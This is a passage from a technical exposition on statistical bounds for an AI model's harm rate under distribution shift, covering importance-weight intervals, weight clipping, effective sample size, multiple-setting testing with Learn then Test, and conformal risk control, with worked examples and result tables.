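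The *smoothness parameter* E limits how much each density can vary within a bin. For every x in bin j, the integral of |p(x) − p(x′)| over all x′ in the bin must be at most E, and the same must hold for q. Without such a condition, the counts would give only the average weight in the bin, and individual inputs could have very different weights.

Suppose half the training cases in group B have a true weight of 2 and a harm rate of 2%, while the other half have a weight of 6 and a harm rate of 10%. The average weight is 4 and the average harm rate is 6%, as in the running example. But group B's harm rate in deployment would be (2 × 2% + 6 × 10%) / 8 = 8%, so the overall rate would be 3.8% instead of 3.0%. Whatever the counts, an interval around the average weight of 4 would account for this difference only if E were large enough to stretch it to both 2 and 6.

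The method divides δ into δ_w for the weights and δ_C for the bound on the error rate. There are 2K shares to estimate, so the method allows each interval to fail with probability δ_w / 2K. (As the paper defines them, the lower and upper limits can each fail with this probability, so the divisor strictly has to be 4K to cover both ends of every interval.) The union bound then limits the chance of any failure to δ_w + δ_C, so the tester can use the same cases for the weights and the bound.

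### The worst case over the intervals

The bound must hold for every combination of weights within the intervals. With thousands of cases, there are too many combinations to try, but the worst one gives each harmful case its largest permitted weight and each harmless case its smallest. This is because a larger weight makes a case more likely to survive Park and colleagues' rejection sampling, and an extra harmful survivor can only raise the bound, while an extra harmless one can only lower it. The algorithm can therefore compute the worst combination directly, without an optimiser that might miss the maximum.

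In the running example, the two groups can serve as bins. The weight is constant within each group, so E can be zero. Suppose the developer has the 10,000 labelled cases from P and 10,000 unlabelled cases from Q, and divides δ equally between the weights and the bound. The weight of group B then lies between about 3.6 and 4.5, and that of group A between about 0.65 and 0.69. With the worst-case weights, rejection sampling keeps about 2,100 cases, of which about 74 are harmful. The resulting bound is about 4.4%, compared with 3.6% when the weights are known.

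This bound is also looser than the 3.7% from the t bound over a range of mixes. Most of the difference arises because the worst case gives group B's harmful cases a weight of 4.5 and its harmless cases 3.6, although they all have the same true weight. Park and colleagues note that the true weights must average 1. Adding this condition would rule out some of the extreme combinations, but it would make the exact worst case hard to compute.

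### How well do the weight intervals work?

Park and colleagues tested the intervals on DomainNet, the collection of images in six styles, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. For ImageNet, the deployment images were either synthetically corrupted or altered by an attack to mislead the classifier. The prediction sets were allowed to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, with δ = 0.00001. Each entry in the table gives the average miss rate and the average number of labels per set over 100 trials.

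| Deployment images | No weights | Classifier's own weights | Binned weights without intervals | Binned weights with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13 labels | 9.7%, 28 | 10.5%, 26 | 7.8%, 40 |
| Paintings | 15.9%, 15 | 9.6%, 38 | 10.3%, 35 | 7.6%, 53 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36 | 8.5%, 203 | 10.7%, 177 | 7.8%, 216 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 12.7%, 9 | 0%, 1,000 | 9.5%, 16 | 6.1%, 36 |
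| Attacked ImageNet | 9.0%, 6 | 0%, 1,000 | 7.4%, 8 | 4.9%, 14 |

Without weights, the miss rate for infographics was more than three times the limit. The classifier's own weights kept the average miss rate under 10% in all five cases, but on ImageNet only because the sets contained every possible label. Binning corrected these weights enough to give useful sets on ImageNet, but without intervals the average miss rate was slightly above 10% for three of the DomainNet styles. Adding intervals brought it below 10% in every case, but made the sets larger than with binned weights alone, by about 50% for sketches and more than 100% for corrupted images.

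These experiments support using the intervals to correct for estimation error in practice. They can't confirm a failure probability as small as 0.00001, because 100 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

They also don't show that the smoothness condition held. In general, the number of bins a tester needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and the images here had 2,048. Park and colleagues used ten bins, each with about 10% of the training distribution, and set E to 0.001. They chose both values heuristically, because calculating E would require estimating the densities in all 2,048 dimensions. The method still met the 10% limit when they set E to zero, which suggests that the bins grouped inputs with similar weights. But if a developer chooses E this way, the guarantee depends on an untested assumption.

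### Weight intervals under label shift

Label shift doesn't require a smoothness assumption, because there are only finitely many labels and each has a single weight. With C for the classifier's confusion matrix under P and q̂ for how often it predicts each label under Q, Lipton and colleagues' equations for the weights are

Cw = q̂.

Si and colleagues use this system to compute weight intervals. With K labels, C has K² entries and q̂ has K. Each entry is the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as "the classifier predicts pneumonia and the patient has pneumonia", so the tester can compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for it. δ must cover all K² + K intervals. Ten labels require 110 intervals, while Park and colleagues' method requires 20 with ten bins.

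Si and colleagues then solve the equations with intervals in place of exact numbers, using an adapted form of *Gaussian elimination*, the standard method of removing unknowns one at a time. Each step replaces an entry c_ij with c_ij − c_ik c_kj / c_kk. When all the entries are positive, the smallest possible result uses the lower limit of c_ij, the upper limits of c_ik and c_kj, and the lower limit of c_kk. The largest possible result uses the opposite limits. If every starting interval contains its true value, so does every later interval, including the final ones for the weights.

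For the earlier medical classifier, which flags 24% of patients in deployment, the equations are

0.08 w_sick + 0.09 w_healthy = 0.24

0.02 w_sick + 0.81 w_healthy = 0.76

Subtracting a quarter of the first equation from the second leaves 0.7875 w_healthy = 0.70, which gives the same weights as before, 0.89 and 2.

Suppose the tester has 10,000 labelled cases from P and 10,000 unlabelled cases from Q, and allows a total failure probability of 0.025 for the six intervals. The top-left entry then lies between about 0.072 and 0.088, and the share of flagged patients in deployment lies between about 0.228 and 0.252. After elimination, w_healthy is between about 0.82 and 0.95, and w_sick is between about 1.5 and 2.6. The weights' intervals are much wider in relative terms than the inputs' intervals, because each elimination step combines several worst cases.

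Si and colleagues' interval formulas require an invertible confusion matrix and a lower limit above zero for every divisor. Si and colleagues expect the second condition to hold if the classifier is accurate enough on all the labels. If the classifier can barely tell two labels apart, a divisor will be close to zero and the intervals will be very wide unless the sample is large.

Si and colleagues pass the intervals to Park and colleagues' worst-case bound. They tested the procedure on five datasets, including chest X-rays, a heart disease survey and news articles, and report that it met its guarantee and gave smaller prediction sets than several alternatives. They found that ignoring the uncertainty in the estimated weights could break the guarantee, as Park and colleagues had found for covariate shift. The label-shift intervals have the firmer theoretical basis because they follow from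 counts and a condition on the classifier that the tester can check, though they still depend on the label-shift assumption.

### When only a limit on the weights is known

If a developer assumes only that no weight exceeds some limit b, the earlier method of multiplying a Clopper–Pearson bound under P by b is still valid. This method can certify a model whose harm rate under P is far below the tolerance, but in the example its bound is 6.9%, which is too high to certify the model.

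More data can't always close this gap. Suppose every input is different, and deployment uses only a quarter of the inputs that occur under P, each with a weight of 4. If that quarter is unrelated to harm, the harm rate stays at 1.5%. If it includes all the harmful inputs, the rate is 6%. No input will appear in both the labelled sample from P and the sample from Q. If the inputs that remain in use also follow no pattern that connects similar inputs, the tester can't use the samples to tell these two cases apart. Adil and Błasiok say that the general problem can't be solved efficiently without some regularity, either in the densities or in the quantity the tester wants to average.

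In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove an impossibility result for a more demanding task. They study a system that can decline to answer questions. The operator wants to certify that at most a share α of its answers are wrong and that it answers at least a share β of the questions in deployment. The second requirement prevents the system from passing by answering almost nothing.

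Their Theorem 6 concerns a tester who has labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q, but knows only that the weights have an upper limit. It shows that, however large the sample, no procedure can match what a tester with known weights can achieve across all the shifts that the limit permits. They prove this with a case where α and β are both one half. The tester can always avoid a false certificate by refusing to certify, but then also refuses systems that meet both requirements, and more data doesn't fix this. The theorem applies to meeting an error limit and a minimum share of answers together, so it doesn't rule out the simple bound of b times the harm rate under P.

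Certification becomes possible again if the weights have enough structure. Liu and colleagues assume that the tester divides the inputs into K cells before seeing the data, and that the weight is exactly constant within each cell. The tester then has only K weights to estimate, and can do so by counting the cases from P and Q in each cell. Error in these estimates also makes certification harder, and in their method this effect increases with the number of cells and with the square of the limit on the weights. In a test of 1,024 simulated settings, their procedure certified 583 with known weights but only 8 with estimated ones, and issued no false certificates with either.

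The running example already has this structure. Under demographic shift, the cells are the demographic groups, and every case in a group has the same weight because the distribution of cases within each group is the same in training and deployment. Under label shift, each label is a cell, but the tester has to infer the labels' shares in deployment from the classifier's predictions. Under covariate shift with images or text, no cells are given in advance, so the developer has to define them and justify assuming that the weight is constant, or nearly constant, within each one.

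### Avoiding the ratio

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) present LR-QR in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*. The method builds prediction sets for deployment without first estimating the density ratio. It learns a threshold h(x) for each input x and includes a label in the prediction set if the label's score is at most h(x). The score measures how poorly the label fits the input.

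To learn the threshold, LR-QR minimises the *pinball loss*, which charges different prices for thresholds that are too high and too low. With the right prices, the best threshold covers the true label at the chosen rate under P. To adapt the threshold to Q, LR-QR adds a penalty proportional to

E_P[ (βh − w)² ],

where β is a number that the method fits together with h. The penalty contains the true weights, but the same expansion as in least-squares fitting reduces it to β²E_P[h²] − 2βE_Q[h] plus a constant. The tester can therefore estimate everything that matters from unlabelled cases. In this way the ratio influences the threshold, but the method never has to produce a separate weight for each input.

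LR-QR's guarantee is weaker than that of the weight intervals. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues prove that its prediction sets reach the desired coverage in deployment up to an error term, which they show how to control. The sets may fall slightly short of a 90% target, whereas Park and colleagues' method guarantees at least 90% with probability 1 − δ if its assumptions hold. LR-QR suits a developer who wants useful prediction sets for images or text and can accept approximate coverage, but it doesn't provide the upper bound on a fixed model's harm rate that a Seldonian safety test compares with the tolerance.

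## How unequal can the weights be before the bound says nothing?

Even when the developer knows the weights exactly, the bound can be too high to be useful. If a small share of cases has most of the weight, a sample of 10,000 may contain only a few of them, and a valid bound has to allow for the possibility that the model might have failed on the ones the sample missed.

### Why the second moment sets the width

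Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derive an exact bound whose margin depends only on the weights:

U = X̄ + √( 2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2b ln(1/δ) / 3n

The derivation starts from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of wH. Since H is never more than 1, that variance can't exceed the second moment of the weights, E_P[w²], so we can use the second moment instead. In the running example the second moment is 2.0, the main term is 3.5 percentage points and the bound is 6.5%. The developer can calculate this margin before labelling any cases, whereas the empirical Bernstein bound, which was 4.2%, needs the outcomes.

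The effective sample size is n divided by the second moment of the weights, so with δ = 0.05 the main term of the margin is about √(6 / effective sample size). An effective sample size of 5,000 gives 3.5 percentage points, and 600 gives 10. At 6, the margin is 100 points and the bound rules nothing out, because no harm rate exceeds 100%. With 10,000 cases, that happens when the second moment reaches about 1,700. But once the second moment passes about 4, the margin alone exceeds 5 points, so the bound could not meet a 5% tolerance even if the model did no harm in the test.

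Bounds that use the outcomes can stay informative with more unequal weights, because harm is rare. If no weight exceeds b, then E_P[w²H²] is at most b × s(Q), which is 4 × 3% = 0.12 in the example. The actual value is 0.10, so this limit is much closer than 2.0. Cortes and colleagues prove a family of limits between the two.

No method based on the weighted mean can avoid depending on the second moment for every model, though. If a model is harmful in every case, its true harm rate is 100%, but the weighted estimate is the average weight in the sample, which has a variance of (E_P[w²] − 1) / n. Cortes and colleagues show that if the developer's set of models includes such a model, the largest error over the set is at least half the corresponding standard error with some fixed probability. That probability is well under 1%, so the result establishes the dependence on the second moment but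 gives little information about typical errors.

They also prove a guarantee for weights that have no upper limit but have a finite second moment. It covers all the models in a class at once, and its margin shrinks as n to the power −3/8, compared with −1/2 for bounded weights. Halving the margin therefore takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times.

### The KL criterion

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, look for the sample size at which the weighted mean usually comes close to the truth. Their answer is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

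KL = E_Q[ln w]

The second moment is also the average of w over deployment, because E_P[w²] = E_Q[w], while KL is the average of ln w over deployment. A few enormous weights can greatly raise the average of w but barely change the average of ln w. exp(KL) is never larger than the second moment. In the running example, KL is 0.6 × ln 0.667 + 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.31, so exp(KL) is 1.4.

More precisely, with n = exp(KL + t) cases, the average error of the plain weighted mean is at most

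√(E_Q[H²]) × ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr_Q( ln w > KL + t/2 ) ).

This is small only if t exceeds the usual fluctuations of ln w in deployment. With exp(KL − t) cases, the estimated harm rate for a model that always does harm will probably be well below 100%. The threshold is therefore sharp only on a logarithmic scale. If ln w typically fluctuates by 3, the sample needed could be about 20 times larger or smaller than exp(KL).

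The KL criterion describes when the estimate is typically good, but a developer who needs 95% confidence can't easily turn it into a bound. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error limits. In the running example, it takes about 120,000 cases to guarantee an average error of one percentage point with their formula, although the standard error with 10,000 cases is only 0.31 points.

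An error of one percentage point also matters much more when the harm rate is 1% than when it is 50%. To measure accuracy relative to a rare event's probability, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace Q in the formula with the distribution of harmful deployment cases. In the example, this raises the threshold from 1.4 to about 93.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the relative error to vanish as the sample grows, even if the distributions change along the way. The condition uses the weight of a harmful case drawn at random from deployment, divided by n × s(Q), the expected total weight of the harmful cases in the sample. The relative error vanishes if and only if this fraction goes to zero in probability. With the developer's 10,000 cases, a harmful case from group B has a weight of 4 out of an expected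 total of 300, or 1.3%. With 200 cases, the expected total would be only 6, so missing one such case could remove most of the estimated harm, which is why the 200-case test was so unreliable.

### How much different shifts cost

The table applies both criteria to five shifts.

| Shift | Second moment | Effective size of 10,000 cases | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census data, in Shifty's experiments | 1.14 | 8,800 | 1.1 |
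| Running example | 2.0 | 5,000 | 1.4 |
| University data, in Shifty's experiments | about 16 | about 600 | about 2.5 |
| 100 normal features, each mean moved by 0.3 | 8,100 | 1.2 | 90 |
| One normal feature, variance doubled | infinite | 0 | 1.2 |

In Giguere and colleagues' Adult shift, the effective sample size is about 88% of the actual sample size, but in their university shift it is only about 6%. One group in the university data grows from 0.6% to 30%, so each of its members has a weight of 50. That group alone contributes 0.006 × 50² = 15 to the second moment of the weights. A sample of 10,000 would include only about 60 people from this group, even though it makes up 30% of deployment.

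Small shifts accumulate across features. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of each moves by 0.3. With one feature, the second moment of the weights is exp(0.3²) = 1.09, so the effective sample size is 91% of the actual one. With all 100, the second moments multiply to give exp(100 × 0.09) = e⁹, or about 8,100. Weights that multiply over a long sequence of decisions can grow in the same way. The KL divergence is half of 9, or 4.5, so exp(KL) is only about 90. A developer with 10,000 cases therefore has far more than the KL criterion suggests are needed, but too few for a useful bound from the second moment.

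Doubling the variance is worse, even with only one feature and when every possible deployment value can also occur in training. If both distributions have the same mean and the deployment variance is v times the training variance, the second moment of the weights is 1 / √(v(2 − v)) for v below 2. It is 1.15 at v = 1.5, 2.3 at v = 1.9 and 7.1 at v = 1.99. At v = 2 and above it is infinite, because the squared weights grow at least as fast in the tails as the training density falls.

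The weighted mean still converges to the truth in this case, and exp(KL) is only 1.2. But if harm is common in the tails, the estimate has no finite standard error, and the usual justification for Student's t bound no longer holds. Hoeffding's inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound, betting and rejection sampling all need a limit b, and neither normal example has one. Liu and Ziebart say that even the second moment is often infinite in practice.

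Cortes and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained classifiers on weighted data from mixtures of normal distributions. Learning succeeded when the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the deployment standard deviation, just above the limit of 0.71 at which the second moment becomes infinite. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training cases, and it varied widely over 40 runs.

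### Why the effective sample size can look healthy

Developers usually compute the effective sample size from the weights in the sample, which is misleading if the sample contains none of the heaviest cases. In the university example, a test set of 200 people has a 30% chance of including nobody from the small group, which makes up 30% of deployment. If the rest count as one group, everyone in such a test set has the same weight. The formula then gives an effective sample size of 200, the highest possible, although the true second moment implies about 12.

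With the 100 shifted features, the effective sample size estimated from a typical sample of 10,000 would be around 40, compared with 1.2 from the true second moment. The estimate is too high because the heaviest weights, which account for most of the second moment, are too rare to appear in the sample.

Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a more extreme case. Suppose there are a million prompts, all equally common in training. In deployment, one of them makes up half of the traffic, and the others share the rest equally. That prompt has a weight of about 500,000, and each of the others has a weight of 0.5. A sample of 10,000 misses the heavily weighted prompt 99% of the time. When it does, all the weights in the sample are equal, so the effective sample size is 10,000. If the model is harmful only on the missing prompt, the estimated harm rate is zero, but the true rate is 50%.

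The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any threshold, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that threshold, whatever the two distributions are. Since some shifts need arbitrarily large samples, a small estimated variance doesn't show that the estimate has converged. This is an argument of principle, because the sample size in the theorem can be up to about 10³⁰³ for a threshold of 0.1. They suspect that self-normalised diagnostics have a similar problem but have not proved it.

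As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the expected share of the total weight that belongs to the heaviest case, with a threshold of perhaps 1%. In the running example, the share is 4 / 10,000, or 0.04%. With the 100 shifted features, it is typically above 10%, which correctly indicates a problem. In the example of the million prompts, the share is only 0.01% when the sample misses the important prompt, so this check fails there too, as they point out.

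A better check uses information about deployment. If the developer knows the group shares, they can calculate the second moment without sampling, as the sum of q(t)² / p(t) over the groups. If they have a formula for w and unlabelled deployment cases, they can estimate it by averaging w over those cases, because E_P[w²] = E_Q[w]. In the prompt example, about half of the deployment cases would have a weight of 500,000, so even a sample of ten would almost certainly reveal the problem. But if the weights come from a classifier and the training data contained no such cases, the classifier's estimates for them may be badly wrong.

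### Clipping makes a model look safer

A common response to extreme weights is to *clip* them, replacing every weight above some limit c with c. This restores an upper limit and reduces the variance, but it also lowers the estimated harm rate. The expected shortfall is

s(Q) − E_P[ min(w, c) H ] = E_P[ (w − c)⁺ H ],

where (w − c)⁺ is the part of the weight above c. The shortfall can't be negative. For a reward or an accuracy, underestimation is cautious, but for a harm rate it is the unsafe direction.

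If the developer clips the weights at 2, group B's weight falls from 4 to 2 and the estimated harm rate falls from 3.0% to 1.8%. The t bound is then about 2.1%, which is below the true rate, and it would fail in almost every sample.

The remedy is to clip the weights of the harmless outcomes instead. Like Hultberg and colleagues, the developer subtracts a lower bound on the weighted harmless rate, E_P[w(1 − H)], from one. Clipping can only lower that rate, so the bound on harm stays valid:

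s(Q) ≤ 1 − E_P[ min(w, c)(1 − H) ].

Using the harmless rate adds variance because nearly all outcomes are harmless. Without clipping, the two estimates differ by exactly 1 − w for each case:

1 − w(1 − H) = wH + (1 − w).

The extra term averages zero, but it varies with the sample's mix of groups. In the running example, it raises the variance of a single observation from 0.099 to 0.96, and the standard error from 0.31 to 0.98 percentage points. The t bound rises from 3.5% to 4.6%, and the empirical Bernstein bound from 4.2% to 6.0%, which is above the 5% tolerance. Since no weight in this example exceeds 4, the developer has no reason to accept these looser bounds.

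Clipping also adds a bias, now in the safe direction. The bias is at most

Δ = E_P[(w − c)⁺] = 1 − E_P[ min(w, c) ],

the total weight that clipping removes. With a limit of 2 in the running example, Δ is 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2, and the estimated harm rate becomes 21.8%. That is valid but useless.

Clipping works much better for the normal feature whose variance doubles. A limit of 10 reduces the second moment from infinity to about 1.4 and adds at most 1.0 percentage point to the estimate. Only about 2% of deployment has weights above 10. With the 100 shifted features, nearly half of deployment has weights above 100. Clipping at 100 would leave a gap of up to 37 points, so the developer would need a very different sample.

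Clipping can also hurt when developers use the weights for training. Cortes and colleagues found that performance didn't change until they clipped the largest 1% of weights, which made it worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors.

### Fitting clipped weights from data

If the developer doesn't know the weights, the rare cases with large weights also make the weights hard to estimate. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) proposes *clipped least-squares importance fitting*, which minimises the same quantity as ordinary least-squares fitting but considers only functions of the form min(w, c). The best such function is the true ratio clipped at c. Clipping during the fit, instead of afterwards, prevents a few extreme cases from distorting the whole function.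 The sample size the guarantee requires depends on c, not on the second moment of the true weights.

The method then estimates Δ as one minus the average fitted weight on a sample from P. Wang and Goel use this estimate to correct prediction sets. If the user wants the sets to contain the true label in 90% of deployment cases, they set the target coverage to 90% plus the estimated Δ plus 5ε, where ε allows for estimation error. With a large enough sample, the actual coverage is, with high probability, between 90% and 90% + 2Δ + 12ε. For Δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.002, the upper limit is 96.4%.

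For the coverage guarantee to hold, the shift must be a covariate shift, the scores that determine the sets must have a continuous distribution, Δ must be at most one half, and the family of functions must contain the true ratio. If the family doesn't contain it, coverage can fall short by an amount that the developer can't estimate. Finding the best clipped function is in general a non-convex optimisation problem, so an algorithm may not find it efficiently.

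With c = 4 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires more than 500 trillion unlabelled cases from P to keep the average error of the fitted weights below 0.01. As with Adil and Błasiok's guarantee, far fewer may be enough in practice.

Wang and Goel tested the clipped method on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, with a target coverage of 80%. In each of 30 trials, they used 20 locations from the training data and 20 new ones. Without weights, average coverage was well below 80%. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction, LR-QR and the clipped method all came close to 80% on average, and the clipped method varied least between trials. But when the weights were limited to 40 or 80, its coverage fell significantly below the target. Wang and Goel warn that using cross-validation to choose the limit can give unstable answers when the weights are heavy-tailed.

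The theorem covers prediction sets whose threshold the method chooses itself, so it doesn't directly bound the harm rate of a fixed model. A developer could adapt the idea by adding Δ and the average error of the fitted weights to the clipped harm estimate, plus a margin for sampling error. With a Δ of 0.02 and an allowance of 0.01 for error in the weights, the estimate would rise by three percentage points before any sampling margin, using more than half of a 5% tolerance.

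## Can the bound choose among many prompts, thresholds or settings?

A developer usually has several versions of a system to choose from. A filter can run at 20 levels of strictness, and a chatbot can start from any of a dozen system prompts, the instructions that precede each conversation. Testing more versions on the same data makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. In the earlier example of 20 models that were all just above the tolerance, the chance that at least one passed was 64%, even though each test had a δ of only 0.05.

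If N unsafe settings are tested independently and each passes with probability δ, the probability of wrongly passing at least one is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses this formula to introduce the *familywise error rate*, which is the name for this probability. With 100 unsafe settings and δ = 0.05, it is 99.4%. Settings tested on the same cases tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the probability, but the developer doesn't know by how much. A correction therefore has to work however the tests depend on each other.

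### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer trains the model and lists the settings to consider before looking at the test data. For each setting, the tester computes a *p-value*, which measures the evidence against the assumption that the risk is above the tolerance α. If the setting is unsafe, the p-value falls below 0.05 with probability at most 5%, below 0.01 with probability at most 1%, and so on. Any of the earlier bounds gives a p-value, namely the smallest δ at which the bound is within the tolerance.

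The choice of formula matters as much here as it did for a single bound. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the p-value that follows from Hoeffding's inequality for n cases with an average loss R̂ below α:

p = exp( −2n(α − R̂)² )

Angelopoulos and colleagues prefer the *Hoeffding–Bentkus* p-value, which is valid for any loss between 0 and 1:

p = min{ exp( −n h(R̂, α) ), e × Pr( Binomial(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉ ) }

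where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ). In the running example, rejection sampling left about 2,500 cases with the deployment mix, 75 of them harmful. For a tolerance of 5%, Hoeffding's p-value is 0.14, which is no use, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is 0.0000015. Since harm here is a yes-or-no outcome, the developer can use the binomial probability without the factor e, which gives 0.00000055.

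The simplest correction, *Bonferroni's*, passes a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/N. By the union bound, the chance of passing any unsafe setting is then at most δ. For the model in the example, the upper bound rises from 3.6% to 4.1% if it is one of 20 settings, and to 4.6% if it is one of 1,000. At a tolerance of 5%, it would pass even as one of 90,000 settings. At a tolerance of 4%, its p-value is about 0.005, so it would pass only as one of ten or fewer. The correction therefore allows many more settings to be tested when a good one lies well inside the tolerance than when the best one is close to it.

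*Fixed sequence testing* avoids dividing δ. The tester orders the settings before seeing the test data, for example from the strictest filter to the most permissive, then tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. An unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. With 20 settings and 2,500 cases, a setting can pass at a 5% tolerance with up to 106 harmful cases, compared with about 94 under Bonferroni.

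The drawback is that one early failure ends the search, even if later settings would have passed. A tester who is unsure of the order can start from several points and divide δ among them, with five starting points getting 0.01 each. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more general scheme in which each setting starts with a share of δ, and when a setting passes, its share goes to its neighbours. If 20 settings start with 0.0025 each and one passes, the next can be tested at 0.005.

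With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings that pass are safe. The developer can therefore pick any of them, and can use the same test data to find the most helpful or accurate one. This is consistent with the earlier warning against training on the safety data because the list of settings is finite and fixed in advance, and the correction covers every setting on it. If the developer writes a new prompt after reading the failures, the correction doesn't cover that prompt.

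Several limits can apply at once, and a setting must pass a separate test for each. This needs no further correction, because a setting that breaks a limit can pass only if the test for that limit gives the wrong result. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, this one doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as a setting becomes stricter, which matters for prompts because they have no natural order.

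### Adding importance weights

Learn then Test assumes that the test cases come from the deployment distribution. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption, but only for covariate shift, by multiplying each case's loss by its importance weight before testing.

With the weighted mean X̄ and the weight limit b, Hoeffding's p-value is exp( −2n(α − X̄)² / b² ), which is 0.61 in the running example for a tolerance α of 5%. The betting method gives a valid p-value of about 1/130,000, which is one divided by its final wealth against a 5% harm rate. With that p-value, the model could pass under Bonferroni's correction even as one of about 6,500 settings tested.

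The weights for a plain harm rate depend on the case, not the setting, so a developer who has to estimate them can do so once for the whole list. If half of δ is set aside for the weights, the settings share the other half. Some rates are harder to bound because the setting decides which cases count. For example, the false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that were flagged wrongly, and a stricter threshold flags fewer cases. According to Liu and colleagues, Almeida and colleagues have a theorem for such rates, but their treatment of estimated weights assumes a certain accuracy rather than deriving it from the data.

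Almeida and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic fraud-detection task, where it had to limit false positives while missing as little fraud as possible, and on an image task, where it had to limit how often a set of labels omitted the true one. They report that direct weighting was consistently less conservative than rejection sampling, missing less fraud and producing smaller label sets. In the running example, rejection sampling was less conservative, with 3.6% compared to 3.9% for betting, so neither approach is better for every shift.

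### A guarantee that holds only on average

Much of the work on reweighting comes from *conformal prediction*, which usually limits only the average loss. A conformal method uses a calibration set to choose a threshold, and then outputs every label whose score is below it. Tibshirani and colleagues extended this to covariate shift in 2019 by weighting the calibration cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalises the idea from missed labels to other losses, and states its goal under shift as

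E[ L(λ̂) ] ≤ α,

where λ̂ is the chosen threshold and L is the loss on a new case. The expectation runs over the calibration set, drawn from P, as well as the new case, drawn from Q.

This is far from a high-probability guarantee, as a small example without any shift shows. Suppose the limit on missed labels is 5% and the developer has 19 calibration cases, with no tied scores. The conformal threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/20, and the miss rate averaged over calibration sets is exactly 5%. But the miss rate for a particular calibration set is above 5% whenever none of its 19 scores falls in the top 5% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. In about 14% of calibration sets, the miss rate is more than twice the limit.

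| Calibration cases | Scores above the conformal threshold | Calibration sets with a miss rate over 5% | Scores above a threshold with δ = 0.05 | Average miss rate with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | Not possible | – |
| 199 | 9 | 46% | 4 | 2.5% |
| 1,999 | 99 | 49% | 83 | 4.2% |

With more data, the miss rate exceeds the limit by less, but the share of calibration sets in which it does so still approaches one half. With 1,999 cases, the miss rate is above 6% in only about 2.5% of calibration sets. A developer with plenty of data may accept that, but promising that the limit holds with 95% probability requires a more cautious threshold and at least 59 cases.

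Unequal weights widen the spread, because a weighted sample behaves like a smaller one. The conformal margin remains tiny. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate mobile apps, includes a weighted rule that adds one imaginary case with the largest weight and the largest loss, and accepts a threshold if

( Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max ) / ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ) ≤ α.

In the running example, this gives 304 / 10,004, or 3.04%, only 0.04 percentage points above the estimate. The tightest exact high-probability bound in the earlier comparison was 3.6%.

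CORA's weights compare how often each app is used in unlabelled deployment data and in the calibration set, and CORA clips them to stay between a lower and an upper limit. CORA doesn't claim that the weighted rule restores the full guarantee unless the assumptions behind the chosen method hold. If estimation or clipping makes the weights wrong, even the average can exceed its limit, as Wang and Goel point out for weighted conformal prediction.

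Conformal methods give a weaker guarantee, but they can handle shifts under which most of the bounds above fail. The guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control* holds even when the weights have no upper limit, provided that they are known and the loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The method computes a separate threshold for each new input using that input's weight, so the threshold can be very strict for the inputs that the calibration set represents worst. For losses that can rise as well as fall, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) again assumes an upper limit on the weights, and part of its margin grows in proportion to that limit.

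### High-probability control under shift

Weighted conformal methods can sometimes meet the stronger standard too. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) prove limits on how often the coverage for a particular data set falls well below its nominal level. A developer who aims for somewhat more coverage than needed can use these limits to turn an average guarantee into a "probably approximately correct" one.

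Hultberg and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee for the choice of threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound for weighted data holds at the threshold selected from those same data. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the risk at the chosen threshold is within the limit and no more than a known amount below it. A rule that satisfied the first guarantee by always choosing the strictest threshold would fail this second condition. Their main method keeps its guarantee at every sample size.

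In these methods, the shift comes from outside the system. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) also aims for high-probability control with importance weights, but where the system's own decisions change the cases it receives.

### Choosing a prompt for a chatbot

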